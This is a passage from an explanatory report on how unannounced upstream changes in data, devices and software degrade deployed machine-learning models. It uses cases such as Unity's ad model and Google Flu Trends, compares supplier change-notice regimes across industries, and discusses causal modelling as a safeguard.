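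An analyst on the earnings call was surprised that one customer's data could do so much damage. According to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *Unity Software Inc (U) 2022 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2022), Ingrid Lestiyo, who ran the advertising business, replied that several incidents had affected the training data and the customer's was one example. Nobody on the call explained what was wrong with the data or said whether the customer had known. The executives rejected Apple's new privacy rules for iPhones as an explanation, although those rules had made Pinpointer more important to the business and its failure more expensive.

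Advertisers got less for their money, so they spent less. The division that includes advertising had a strong January, then slowed significantly in February and March. John Riccitiello, Unity's chief executive, said falling revenue was one of the early signals, and that the team then worked out how much each problem had contributed. He said advertisers were so data-driven that they reacted to differences of tenths of a percentage point. Their spending in effect measured the model's accuracy, and seems to have been more sensitive than Unity's own monitoring. Riccitiello admitted that the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency".

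Unity's model had learned from the bad data, so converting the inputs, as in the thermometer case, would not have been enough. The company had to rebuild the data, retrain the model and then wait for advertisers to notice the improvement. Riccitiello said most of the data's value comes from the latest 90 to 180 days. The damage would therefore have faded by itself, but over months. Unity also began installing systems to monitor its data, raise alerts and recover from faults.

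In May 2022, the company forecast that the problems would cost it about $110 million in revenue that year, with roughly 60% of the loss in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate covered one customer's bad data, the platform fault, the months of recovery and the delay to new features while staff made repairs. The recovery was slower than forecast. In its second-quarter results, Unity (2022) reported that the division's revenue was 13% lower than a year earlier, and it cut its forecast for the company's annual revenue from $1.35–1.425 billion to $1.3–1.35 billion. On that quarter's call, the company said that it had fixed the data problems and that Pinpointer was getting more accurate (transcript from Equibles, 2022). It blamed the slow return of revenue on the economy and on the difficulty of predicting when a recovery would start.

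The cost of the faults alone is therefore uncertain. A trial might have revealed more, but a shareholder suit about Pinpointer, filed in July 2022, was dismissed in April 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

### Google Flu Trends and Google's search page

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure from doctors' reports, but a week or two later. Google had compared 50 million search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best.

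Google revised Google Flu Trends after it missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model put that season's peak three weeks late.

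If an estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the time of year. Lazer and colleagues showed that projecting the CDC's old figures forward, without any search data, gave an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two methods reduced the average error to 0.23 points.

That much is well established, but the cause is not. Lazer and colleagues suspected changes to Google's search service. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could prompt someone who had typed a general question about flu to look up treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could increase flu-related searches while the number of people with flu stayed the same,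 which would make it a recording change by the company that also ran the model.

Their evidence for this was indirect. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google had never published the model's 45 search terms, so the researchers had to look for likely ones with a public tool. That tool covered only national data, while Google had built the model on regional data. The researchers presented the search changes as the more likely cause but did not claim to have proved it.

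A common alternative explanation is that news reports about flu led healthy people to search for it. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, gives this explanation and adds that the model couldn't distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Lazer and colleagues objected that the model had handled earlier flu scares and that no scare lasts for two years. This is a good argument that news coverage wasn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the search page caused the failure.

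The model may also have been weak from the start. Google had only 1,152 data points to match against 50 million search terms, so some terms were bound to fit by chance or because they were popular in winter. Its engineers had removed searches about high school basketball by hand. A model that partly detects winter can fail without any upstream change, and this may be why Google's model missed a pandemic that began outside the flu season.

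Google recalibrated the model for the 2013–14 season and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Google could have avoided the worst errors without determining what caused them. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of Google's and the CDC's figures. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% over five flu seasons and by 80% in 2012–13.

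### From change to detection

Only some of these accounts give both the date of the change and the date someone noticed its effects. Where a company gives only the repair date, the delay in the table is an upper limit.

| Change | When someone noticed or repaired it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's database permissions, 11:05 on 18 November 2025 | An automated test failed at 11:31 | 26 minutes |
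| Anthropic's routing error, 5 August 2025 | Investigation opened in late August | About three weeks |
| Anthropic's corrupted text, 25 August 2025 | Reversed on 2 September | At most 8 days |
| Anthropic's compiler bug, exposed 25 or 26 August 2025 | Reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September | At most 10 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 26 March 2026 | Fixed on 10 April | At most 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limits, 16 April 2026 | Removed on 20 April | At most 4 days |
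| Unity's faults, date not given | Revenue slowed from February 2022 | Unknown |
| Google's search suggestions, reported June 2011 | Press reports in February 2013 | About 20 months, if they were the cause |

Cloudflare noticed its failure by far the fastest because its new proxy crashed, but its staff needed another two hours to find the right file. Anthropic dealt with the corrupted text and the compiler bug sooner than with the routing error, but by then users' complaints had prompted an investigation. In the slower cases, people outside the company often had the best evidence: Claude's users had its answers, Unity's advertisers had their returns, and the CDC had counts of doctor visits. Google's 20 months are the hardest to excuse because the correct figures were public within a week or two of each estimate, though Google may well have noticed the errors before the press did.

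## The case for making suppliers announce changes

In most of the cases above, somebody knew about the change before it affected any data. Cloudflare's engineers chose when to change the database permissions, and whoever upgraded the Scottish X-ray machines knew the date of each upgrade. The people responsible for the models either didn't know about the change or didn't connect it with the model. If everyone who changed an upstream process warned those who depend on it, operators could test their models in advance instead of having to infer from bad predictions that something had changed.

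The argument is mostly about cost. Suppose the thermometer supplier plans a recalibration that lowers every reading by two degrees, and that summer temperatures at a care home vary from day to day with a standard deviation of ten degrees. Without a warning, the health service can only compare average readings from before and after. To detect a shift of size δ in readings with standard deviation σ, a standard statistical test needs about

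n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

independent readings on each side. (This gives an 80% chance of finding a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.) Here n is about 390, or more than four summers before the change and four after. The true number would be higher because hot days come in runs, and adding more homes would hardly help because they share the same weather. Even then, the service could not tell the recalibration from a run of cooler summers.

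If the supplier instead gives notice and sends a new thermometer, staff can hang it next to an old one. Both measure the same air, so the weather doesn't affect the comparison, and about ten readings will show the difference. The supplier has to write only one notice, while without it every customer would have to investigate. The notice can also arrive before the first bad prediction, whereas a method that monitors live data can't detect a change until the data have changed.

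Several industries already have rules about change notices. Most of these rules are older than the current use of machine learning, and they differ in who must give notice and of which changes.

### Product change notices in electronics

A company that builds car electronics or medical monitors depends on chips from other firms, so an unannounced change to a chip can spoil a whole product line. Chip makers therefore send customers product change notices. The current standard for these notices is J-STD-046A, *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025), from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body.

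Under this standard, a supplier announces major changes that affect a product's form, fit or function, or that harm its quality or reliability. "Form" means roughly how a part looks, "fit" its dimensions and "function" how it performs. According to Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)*, the company's notices describe the change and the reason for it, list the affected products and estimate the impact. They also include test results or a test schedule, and the dates when samples and the changed product will ship.

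Suppliers commonly give 90 days' notice of a change, as the chip maker NXP does. If a customer does not acknowledge a notice within 30 days, NXP treats the change as accepted, which the standard allows. Buyers may not get notices unless they arrange for them. ECIA's *Product Change Notifications* (2015), a position paper from a trade association for component makers and distributors, counted a recent buyer as a customer only if its contract required notices. Other buyers had to ask for them, and the supplier had to agree.

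The car industry has more detailed rules. *Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2021), from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, comes with long lists of possible changes and specifies whether each one calls for a full notice, a note for information only, or nothing. This can depend on whether the supplier sees a potential impact on the customer. A redesigned pressure sensor requires a full notice whether or not the supplier sees a potential impact. Modified firmware (the software built into a chip) requires a full notice if the supplier sees a potential impact, and an information note if not. An adjustment to a manufacturing process within its specification requires no notice if the supplier sees no potential impact.

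The lists also assign each change a level of testing. At level C, the supplier tests the component alone. At level B, the customer may also need to check that it can still mount the component on its circuit boards. Level A, the only level that resembles testing a model, is for changes that could affect the finished application, such as an engine control unit, and the customer investigates them there.

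Under ZVEI's timetable, the customer has two weeks to acknowledge a notice and another four weeks to state which tests and samples it needs. Testing should take four weeks at level C and 12 weeks at level B, while level A has no fixed limit. If the customer needs samples, the testing period starts only once it has them. A customer can reject a change, but the supplier then decides whether to cancel the change, stop making the product or do something else. ZVEI's *Guideline for Customer Notifications* (2024), a newer edition, keeps the same sequence of steps.

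The tests in an ordinary change notice may reveal little about whether a model will still work. *Final Product/Process Change Notification*, from the chip maker onsemi, lists how many parts failed under heat, damp and repeated switching. In one test, none of 231 parts failed after 1,000 cycles between −65°C and 150°C. The notice also states that the electrical characteristics "are not impacted". These results are good evidence that the new part will last. But a temperature sensor could pass every such test and still read a degree lower than its predecessor, with both inside their specified tolerance. A model trained on the old sensor's readings would have learned that sensor's particular offset, which no data sheet mentions.

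### Supplier agreements for medical devices

Regulators give notices more force in medicine. ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device makers, calls for a written agreement, "as applicable", in which a supplier promises to notify the device maker before changing a product in a way that affects whether it can still meet the maker's "specified purchase requirements" (clause 7.4.2, quoted in Advisera's *Purchasing information*, 2022).

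This standard is now part of US law. The FDA's new quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026, according to the agency's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The rule's text, in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), requires makers of finished devices to follow ISO 13485. If a maker breaks the rule, its device is legally "adulterated", and both the device and the people responsible are subject to regulatory action. Instructions dated August 2026, as summarised by MedDeviceGuide, also tell international auditors to verify that these agreements exist in writing.

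The new wording may have narrowed the duty. According to MedDeviceGuide, the earlier US rule required purchasing documents to include, where possible, an agreement that suppliers would report changes in the product or service. The rule did not limit this to changes that affected the purchase requirements. Under the ISO wording, what the supplier must report depends on the device maker's specification. If an AI company buys a sensor and specifies only an accuracy of plus or minus two degrees, the supplier can shift every reading by one degree without reporting it. To be told of such a shift, the AI company would have to specify the stability of the readings in its order.

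A device maker also has its own duties once it hears of a change from any source. The *Quality Systems White Paper* from AAMI, a US medical technology association, explains that the ISO standard requires the maker to determine whether the change affects the device or how the company makes it.

The US rule does not apply to companies that make only components, though it encourages them to consider its provisions. Their duty to give notice comes from their contracts. That leaves a large gap for hospital AI, where the most important upstream process is often another finished device. The Scottish screening service had X-ray machines from one company and was testing an AI program from another. If the AI company bought nothing from the maker of the machines, they had no purchasing agreement that could have required the maker to tell the AI company about the software upgrade.

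### Planned changes to the model itself

Another FDA instrument, the predetermined change control plan, might fill this gap, judging by its name. It lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes to a device when applying to sell the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices two years later.

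In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make, such as retraining the model on new data. It sets out a protocol for making and testing them, including the data it will use and the performance the new version must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application.

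The plans therefore cover changes that a manufacturer makes to its own model. An upstream change usually comes from someone else, who never had to see the plan. A hospital's record system can acquire new codes, or a laboratory can replace its blood test, without anyone modifying the AI device, so the plan does not apply. The manufacturer often could not have described the change in advance, because it did not know anyone would make it.

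The FDA's guidance allows these plans to cover some changes to a device's inputs, such as making a model work with images from another maker's scanner. A mammography company could write a plan for recalibrating its threshold whenever a machine gets new software, which would let it respond to an upgrade quickly. But the company would first have to find out about the upgrade. The plan makes a notice from the machine's supplier more useful, but it doesn't require the supplier to send one.

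### Notices of weather-model upgrades

Weather services have long had users whose models depend on the output of another model. A physical forecast model might predict temperatures at an airport that are two degrees too high on average because it represents a nearby hill badly. Forecasters correct this by regressing observed temperatures on forecast ones, a method called model output statistics. If an improvement to the physical model later removes the error, the regression still subtracts two degrees, making the corrected forecast two degrees too cold.

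The US National Weather Service and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) both issue public notices of model upgrades. They commonly run the new version alongside the old one before the switch and make its output available for testing, so users can compare the two versions' forecasts for the same day.

A few weeks of parallel forecasts contain few heatwaves or hurricanes, so some upgrades also come with forecasts of past weather. When the United States upgraded its global ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) in September 2020, it used the new version to forecast about three decades of past weather. Users could refit their corrections on these "reforecasts" without waiting for new data. This is probably more test material than any other regime discussed here provides. A weather service can produce it from stored observations, whereas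 a hospital can run a new blood test on past patients only if it kept their samples.

AI forecasting has created more such users. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a version of its GraphCast model on ECMWF's operational data from 2016 to 2021. This version starts each forecast from the same kind of data, so an ECMWF upgrade can alter its inputs even if nobody at Google has changed the model.

### Bank guidance on vendor models and data

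US bank regulators put almost the whole burden on the buyer. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, letter SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to apply the same principles to vendors' products as to their own models, according to a passage quoted by RiskSpan, a company that validates such models. It also told banks to verify that internal and external inputs remained accurate and complete, and to expect vendors to monitor their models and disclose the results to clients.

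The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April as SR 26-2, replaced that letter. Its section on vendors covers purchased data and parameter values as well as complete models. It says banks should understand and validate what they buy, even when the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret, and keep checking that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. The section does not call for vendors to announce changes or for banks to demand that they do.

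Suppose a credit bureau changes how it counts missed payments. Under the guidance, the bank's monitoring should detect that its loan model has become less reliable. But since loan outcomes arrive late, a sentence in the contract requiring the bureau to announce such changes would protect the bank much sooner.

The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It therefore does not cover a bank's use of someone else's language model, which depends on an upstream process like the one that failed at Anthropic in 2025. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on the excluded systems.

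### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the company that puts an AI system on the market (the "provider") and the organisation that uses one (the "deployer"). The duties discussed here apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring.

Article 25 requires the provider of such a system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes that the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies could well include advance notice of changes, but the article does not mention it. Suppliers who release a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

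Article 26 requires deployers to make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control the data. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report to the provider where relevant, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data, some of which may come from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime.

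Much of this information would be passed on after something has gone wrong. If the credit bureau changes how it counts missed payments, the bank might notice odd scores and tell the provider, which would then investigate. It is less clear whether the bureau itself has to warn anyone. If the provider buys the bureau's data, Article 25 arguably covers the data as a service. If the bank buys the data separately, the provider may have no agreement with the bureau, as with the X-ray machines. A careful provider could address this by stating in its instructions which version of the bureau's data the system is designed to use. The bank would then have a reason to check with the bureau and to report a new version.

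Providers and deployers who breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act does not list component suppliers among those subject to these fines. None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

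### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who tells whom | What triggers a notice | How long before | Test material | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics (J-STD-046) | Supplier tells customers | A major change to form, fit or function, or harm to quality or reliability | Commonly 90 days | Test results or a schedule, and a date for samples | Whatever the contract provides |
| Car electronics (ZVEI) | Component maker tells its customer | A change on an agreed list, or any with a potential impact | Long enough for testing: 12 weeks in all at level C, 20 at level B, open at level A | Test results, and samples if the customer needs them | Whatever the contract provides |
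| Medical devices (ISO 13485 and the US rule) | Supplier tells device maker | A change that affects the purchase requirements | Before the change, with no fixed period | None required | Regulators can act against the device maker; the contract governs the supplier |
| Weather forecasting | Weather service tells the public | An upgrade of the forecast model | Usually weeks or months | Often parallel forecasts, sometimes reforecasts | Users rarely have a remedy |
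| US banking (SR 26-2) | No duty to tell; the bank monitors | None | None | None | No criticism for ignoring the guidance alone |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Supplier informs provider as agreed; deployer reports to provider | Whatever the agreement specifies; for deployers, a risk or serious incident | None set | Technical access, if the agreement includes it | Fines for providers and deployers |

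Only the electronics and weather regimes routinely provide both advance notice and something to test, and no regulator enforces either regime. They probably work as well as they do because customers would otherwise complain or leave. Medical device law has real penalties but requires less information.

### From a notice to a retest

A notice protects a model only if someone acts on it in time. In the heat example, suppose that on 1 March the health service receives notice that the thermometers will soon contain a sensor chip from another factory. The supplier considers the function unchanged because both chips are accurate to within two degrees. The notice sets the same deadlines as a real one that Renesas, a Japanese chip maker, issued in 2026. Customers who don't acknowledge it within 30 days are treated as having approved the change, and those who do have 90 days from receipt to object.

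The service's purchasing department must first find out that a model is involved, which it can do only if somebody has kept a list of which models use which inputs. The department finds the heat model on the list and passes the notice to the team that runs it. The team acknowledges the notice before 31 March and asks for ten of the new thermometers.

When the new thermometers arrive, staff hang each one beside an old thermometer. They also put some pairs in a heated cabinet, because spring weather will not reach the temperatures at which the model matters. The new thermometers read 0.3 degrees lower than the old ones at 60°F and 1.5 degrees lower at 95°F. In the notation used earlier, the staff have measured how P(X* given X) will change.

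The team can now retest the model without waiting for summer. It takes last year's readings, lowers each by the gap for that temperature, and runs the model on both versions:

| Last summer's data | Alerts | Correct alerts | Recall (of 200 emergencies) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 250 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| As the new thermometers would have read | 210 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
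| New readings, with the gap added back | 249 | 149 | 0.745 | 0.60 |

Without a correction, the model would have missed 20 more emergencies. A team that looked only at precision would have thought the model had improved slightly. Adding the gap back restores nearly all the lost recall, so the team does not need to retrain it.

Before the 90 days end on 30 May, the team tells the supplier that it will accept the change if each thermometer sends its version number with every reading. The team needs the version number because the city will have both kinds of thermometer for some weeks, and only the new ones need the correction. The team also leaves a few pairs in place until after the first heatwave, in case ten thermometers in a cabinet were not typical.

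A customer's deadline to object can pass before it has samples to test. Renesas planned to ship samples of its changed product in July 2026, but a customer who received the notice in March would have had to object by the end of June. ZVEI's rule avoids this problem by starting the testing period when the samples arrive.

### Can a supplier know which changes matter?

The main objection to relying on notices is that many suppliers have never seen the models that depend on them. The Scottish upgrade barely affected the human readers, so the maker of the X-ray machines had little reason to think it would disrupt anyone's AI. In electronics, too, the supplier often decides which changes are significant. Awinic's *Product Change Notices (PCNs)* promises 90 days' notice of significant changes but reserves the right to make others without notice if they don't affect form, fit, function, quality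 or reliability. A supplier could apply that test honestly and still make a change that breaks a model. If it announced every change instead, customers would soon stop reading the notices.

Supporters of notices reply that the customer can work out what the model is sensitive to and turn that into a limit the supplier can check without understanding the model. IMDRF's *Guidance on the Control of Products and Services Obtained from Suppliers* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, describes a similar procedure. The device maker identifies a product's "critical attributes", the characteristics that could affect the device if they changed. It then arranges with the supplier that each will tell the other about relevant changes in good time. The draft applies the same principles to suppliers within the same company, as in Cloudflare's case.

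For the thermometers, the health service could replay last summer's data with larger and larger shifts in the readings until recall fell by more than it was willing to accept. If that happened at 0.5 degrees, the agreement would require the supplier to give notice whenever the average reading at a true 95°F moved by more than that. The supplier could check this in its own laboratory without knowing anything about the heat model.

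Agreed limits fail when a model relies on something that nobody thought to list. An image model may use fine texture or noise that no radiologist would mention, and its developers may not know that it does. Samples protect better in such cases because the operator can run the whole model on them and see whether the output changes. Qorvo's *Supplier Process Change Request (PCR) Work Instructions* shows how strictly a customer can insist on samples. Qorvo, itself a chip maker, first reviews a supplier's test report on a proposed change to certain components. If Qorvo approves the report, the supplier may make only the samples Qorvo requests, and full production with the change can begin once they pass Qorvo's tests.

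IMDRF's draft also includes inspecting goods on arrival, to catch changes that suppliers didn't announce. In one of its examples, a manufacturer measures every unit of a low-risk component for a year, and then only a sample if fewer than 2.5% were defective. An operator could likewise test every new batch of thermometers before sending them to the homes.

Requiring suppliers to announce changes works well where the two sides have a contract and the customer has some power. Qorvo can refuse to buy from a supplier that ignores its rules. A small AI company cannot make a large X-ray machine manufacturer delay a software update, but a hospital that buys from both could put the requirement into its tenders. The manufacturer might then be able to supply the same raw images processed with both the old and new software, so no patient would need a second X-ray. Software teams have lighter arrangements,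 such as data contracts and the option to stay on an old version.

Waiting can also do harm. A supplier shouldn't leave a security hole open for 90 days so that customers can retest their models, and ZVEI's guideline allows suppliers and customers to agree on exceptions for emergencies. Some changes are also too frequent for a person to review. Cloudflare rebuilds its feature file every five minutes, so only an automatic test can replace a notice there.

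Notices also depend on someone knowing what they have changed. Anthropic could have announced that it was removing an old workaround, but not that the removal would expose a compiler bug it didn't know about. Sometimes nobody decides to make the change. When doctors at the Boston hospital began to take fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay, the sepsis label moved by three hours, and it is hard to say who should have announced that.

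## The case for predicting from causes

Some changes will come without notice, so another approach is to build models that can withstand them. On this view, a model should predict an outcome from its causes, so that it keeps working when staff, software or payment rules change.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Separate mechanisms produce the variables in a dataset. In the heat example, the weather sets the temperature, the human body determines who falls ill at that temperature, and the nurses' habits determine how many complaints of dizziness end up in a care home's logbook.
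2. An upstream change usually alters only some of these mechanisms. A new rule about what to write in the logbook affects neither the weather nor the body.
3. The mechanism that leads from the causes to the outcome therefore survives changes elsewhere.
4. So a model of that mechanism keeps working. A model that predicts emergencies from yesterday's logbook entries may fail under the new rule, but a model that uses temperature and age should not.

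### Cars, inflation and autonomy

Economists worried about this problem long before anyone deployed a machine-learning model. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated it with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between the position of the accelerator and the car's top speed. That relation is enough for driving on that road, but it can fail if any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo used Ragnar Frisch's term "autonomy" to describe this difference. A relation has more autonomy the more kinds of change it would continue to hold under.

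A relation can predict accurately for decades without being autonomous, simply because nothing it depends on has happened to change. Years of accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that it will survive the next change. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations took factual knowledge and some intuition about how the world works, not just calculation.

In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used a similar argument against the models that governments relied on to choose economic policies. In past data, years of high inflation tended to be years of high output, and the models implied that a government could permanently raise output by permanently raising inflation. Lucas offered a different explanation of the data. A firm sees the price of its own product at once, but not prices in general. If its price rises more than it expected prices to rise, it partly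 mistakes this for higher demand and produces more. In simplified form,

output above normal = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so firms expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output will be 1% above normal, and an economist with data on inflation and output will find a dependable relation between them. But if the government relies on that relation and makes 4% the new average to raise output, firms will come to expect 4%, and output will return to normal instead of staying 1% above it.

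Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence of how the economy would respond to a new policy. Hospitals also respond to policy, as when they documented more sepsis after a change in how they were paid for it. Lucas thought responses to a new policy would be predictable only if the people affected understood it, which is another reason to announce changes.

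### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues stated the idea for machine learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how common each value of the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. Species have different genomes, but the basic splicing mechanism is probably much the same in all of them, so a model that learned it in one species might work in another.

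If X causes Y, one can write the joint distribution as

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X),

where each factor describes a separate mechanism. When P(X) changes, P(Y given X) stays as it was, which is covariate shift. One could also write the distribution as P(Y) × P(X given Y), and the arithmetic would be equally correct. But these factors don't correspond to mechanisms, so a change in P(X) would usually alter both.

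Even when P(Y given X) stays the same, a model may need retraining, because it learned the relation from limited data, mostly at common values of X. A heat model trained on data with few days above 100°F may be badly wrong at 110°F, even though the human body's response to heat hasn't changed.

Some indirect evidence supports the independence assumption. If P(X) contains no information about P(Y given X), then giving a model extra unlabeled inputs should not help it predict an effect from its cause, though it may help it predict a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in results from three earlier studies, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing. This suggests that mechanisms are often separate within a dataset, but it doesn't show whether the useful ones stay the same when a hospital replaces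 its software.

### The hour of a blood test

Many inputs in hospital records reflect how the hospital works. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well such inputs predict whether a patient will be alive about three years later, using the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals. For each of 272 types of laboratory test, they compared the test's result with its timing by adding each to a model that already used age, sex and race. Timing meant the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type.

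The result or timing of a test improved the predictions for 174 types of test, and the timing was more useful than the result for 118 of these (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those whose count was too low at 4 pm and 91.4% of those whose count was too high at 4 pm.

Doctors seldom order a blood test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient, so the hour of a test partly reflects their judgement, even though it has no effect on the patient's health. The hour also depends on hospital routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals collect many inpatients' samples in the early morning to have the results ready when doctors do their rounds. If a hospital moved its rounds to the afternoon, a 4 am test would be more likely to mean that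 a doctor was worried.

Agniel and colleagues did not test what happens when a routine changes, but they warned that a model with such inputs might be useful only at the two hospitals it came from, and that it would need updating as practices changed. They did not recommend discarding the timing. In the comparison that included patients' previous tests, the best model for 127 of 210 types of test used both the timing and the result.

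Strictly, the test result isn't a cause of death either. Agniel and colleagues note that bacteria make a patient ill, while the high white cell count is only a sign of them. Predicting only from causes would therefore mean discarding both the count and the hour, even though the count depends mostly on the patient's body and the hour mostly on the hospital.

### What a non-causal input is worth

A small example shows what a model gains from an input like the hour of a test, and what it risks. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate Y, the severity of a wound infection, before the laboratory confirms it. X1 is how contaminated the wound was, and X2 is how many blood tests the doctors have ordered. All three are scores with an average of zero. X1 has a variance of 1, and

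Y = X1 + noise

X2 = Y + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1. Contamination influences severity, so X1 is a causal feature. The number of tests is a correlational feature, because severity influences it and not the other way round.

The best prediction from X1 alone is X1 itself. Its error is the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 1. The best prediction from both inputs is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2. Its error is half the noise in Y minus half the noise in X2, so adding X2, the number of tests, halves the mean squared error to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

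Then the hospital starts ordering tests on a schedule unrelated to severity, which turns X2 into pure noise with a variance of 1. The model that uses only X1 is unaffected. The error of the two-input model is now 0.5 X1, plus the noise in Y, minus 0.5 X2. Its variance is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5.

Suppose instead that the testing policy stays the same but a failed database join records X1 as zero for every patient. The model that uses only X1 now predicts zero for everyone, so its error equals the variance of Y, which is 2. The two-input model now predicts 0.5 X2, and its error rises only to 0.75.

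| Inputs | No change | X2 becomes noise | X1 recorded as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only (the cause) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X2 only (the effect) | 0.67 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Relying on the cause protects the hospital from the change in testing policy but makes the failed join much more harmful. Using several inputs limits the harm from losing any one of them, and a model that keeps only the causes loses some of that protection.

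The protection also reduces accuracy for as long as nothing changes. If the new schedule were in force for less than half of the model's working life, the two-input model would have the lower average error. If the doctors only became less responsive to severity, so that X2 = cY + noise with c below 1, the two-input model would still be better until c fell to about 0.38. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the general point that a small shift may not be enough to cancel the advantage of a model that uses correlational features. A hospital might still prefer the steadier model if a period of very bad predictions would do more harm than years of slightly worse ones.

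### Predicting from symptoms

Many medical models have to work backwards, because diseases cause the symptoms that doctors observe. Suppose that 80% of a clinic's flu patients have a fever, as do 10% of its other patients. When 10% of all its patients have flu, the chance that a patient with a fever has flu is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.47.

In an epidemic, when 40% have flu, the same calculation gives 0.84. Flu causes fever as often as before, but the correct prediction has nearly doubled. So a stable mechanism doesn't guarantee a stable prediction when the model predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend learning how the disease produces symptoms and combining this with its current frequency. The clinic would need a good estimate of that frequency, which can be hard to get early in an epidemic.

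Symptoms are safer predictors when combined with causes. In the wound example, suppose the hospital starts to receive a wider range of patients and the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4. The error of the model that uses only X2 rises from 0.67 to 1, but the error of the two-input model stays at 0.5 because X1 already captures how the patients differ. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) develops a method for combining causes and effects. It requires that the shift not change how the effects are produced. That is plausible for a fever when a clinic's patients change, but much less plausible for the number of tests when a hospital changes its management.

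### Drawing what may change

Whether an input is a cause or an effect therefore matters less than whether the mechanism behind it is likely to change. Selection diagrams record which mechanisms may change. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses them to decide when the results of an experiment on one population also apply to another.

An ordinary causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A selection diagram adds square nodes, labelled S, which point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between populations. If two cities differ only in how old their residents are, S points to age. If the ages are the same but another variable depends on age differently in each city, S points to that variable. Leaving out an arrow from S to a variable is a strong claim, because it assumes that the variable arises in the same way in every population.

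Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, apply these diagrams to prediction. In their example, a model predicts whether a patient has lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. The records don't include smoking. Prescription habits vary between hospitals, so S points to aspirin.

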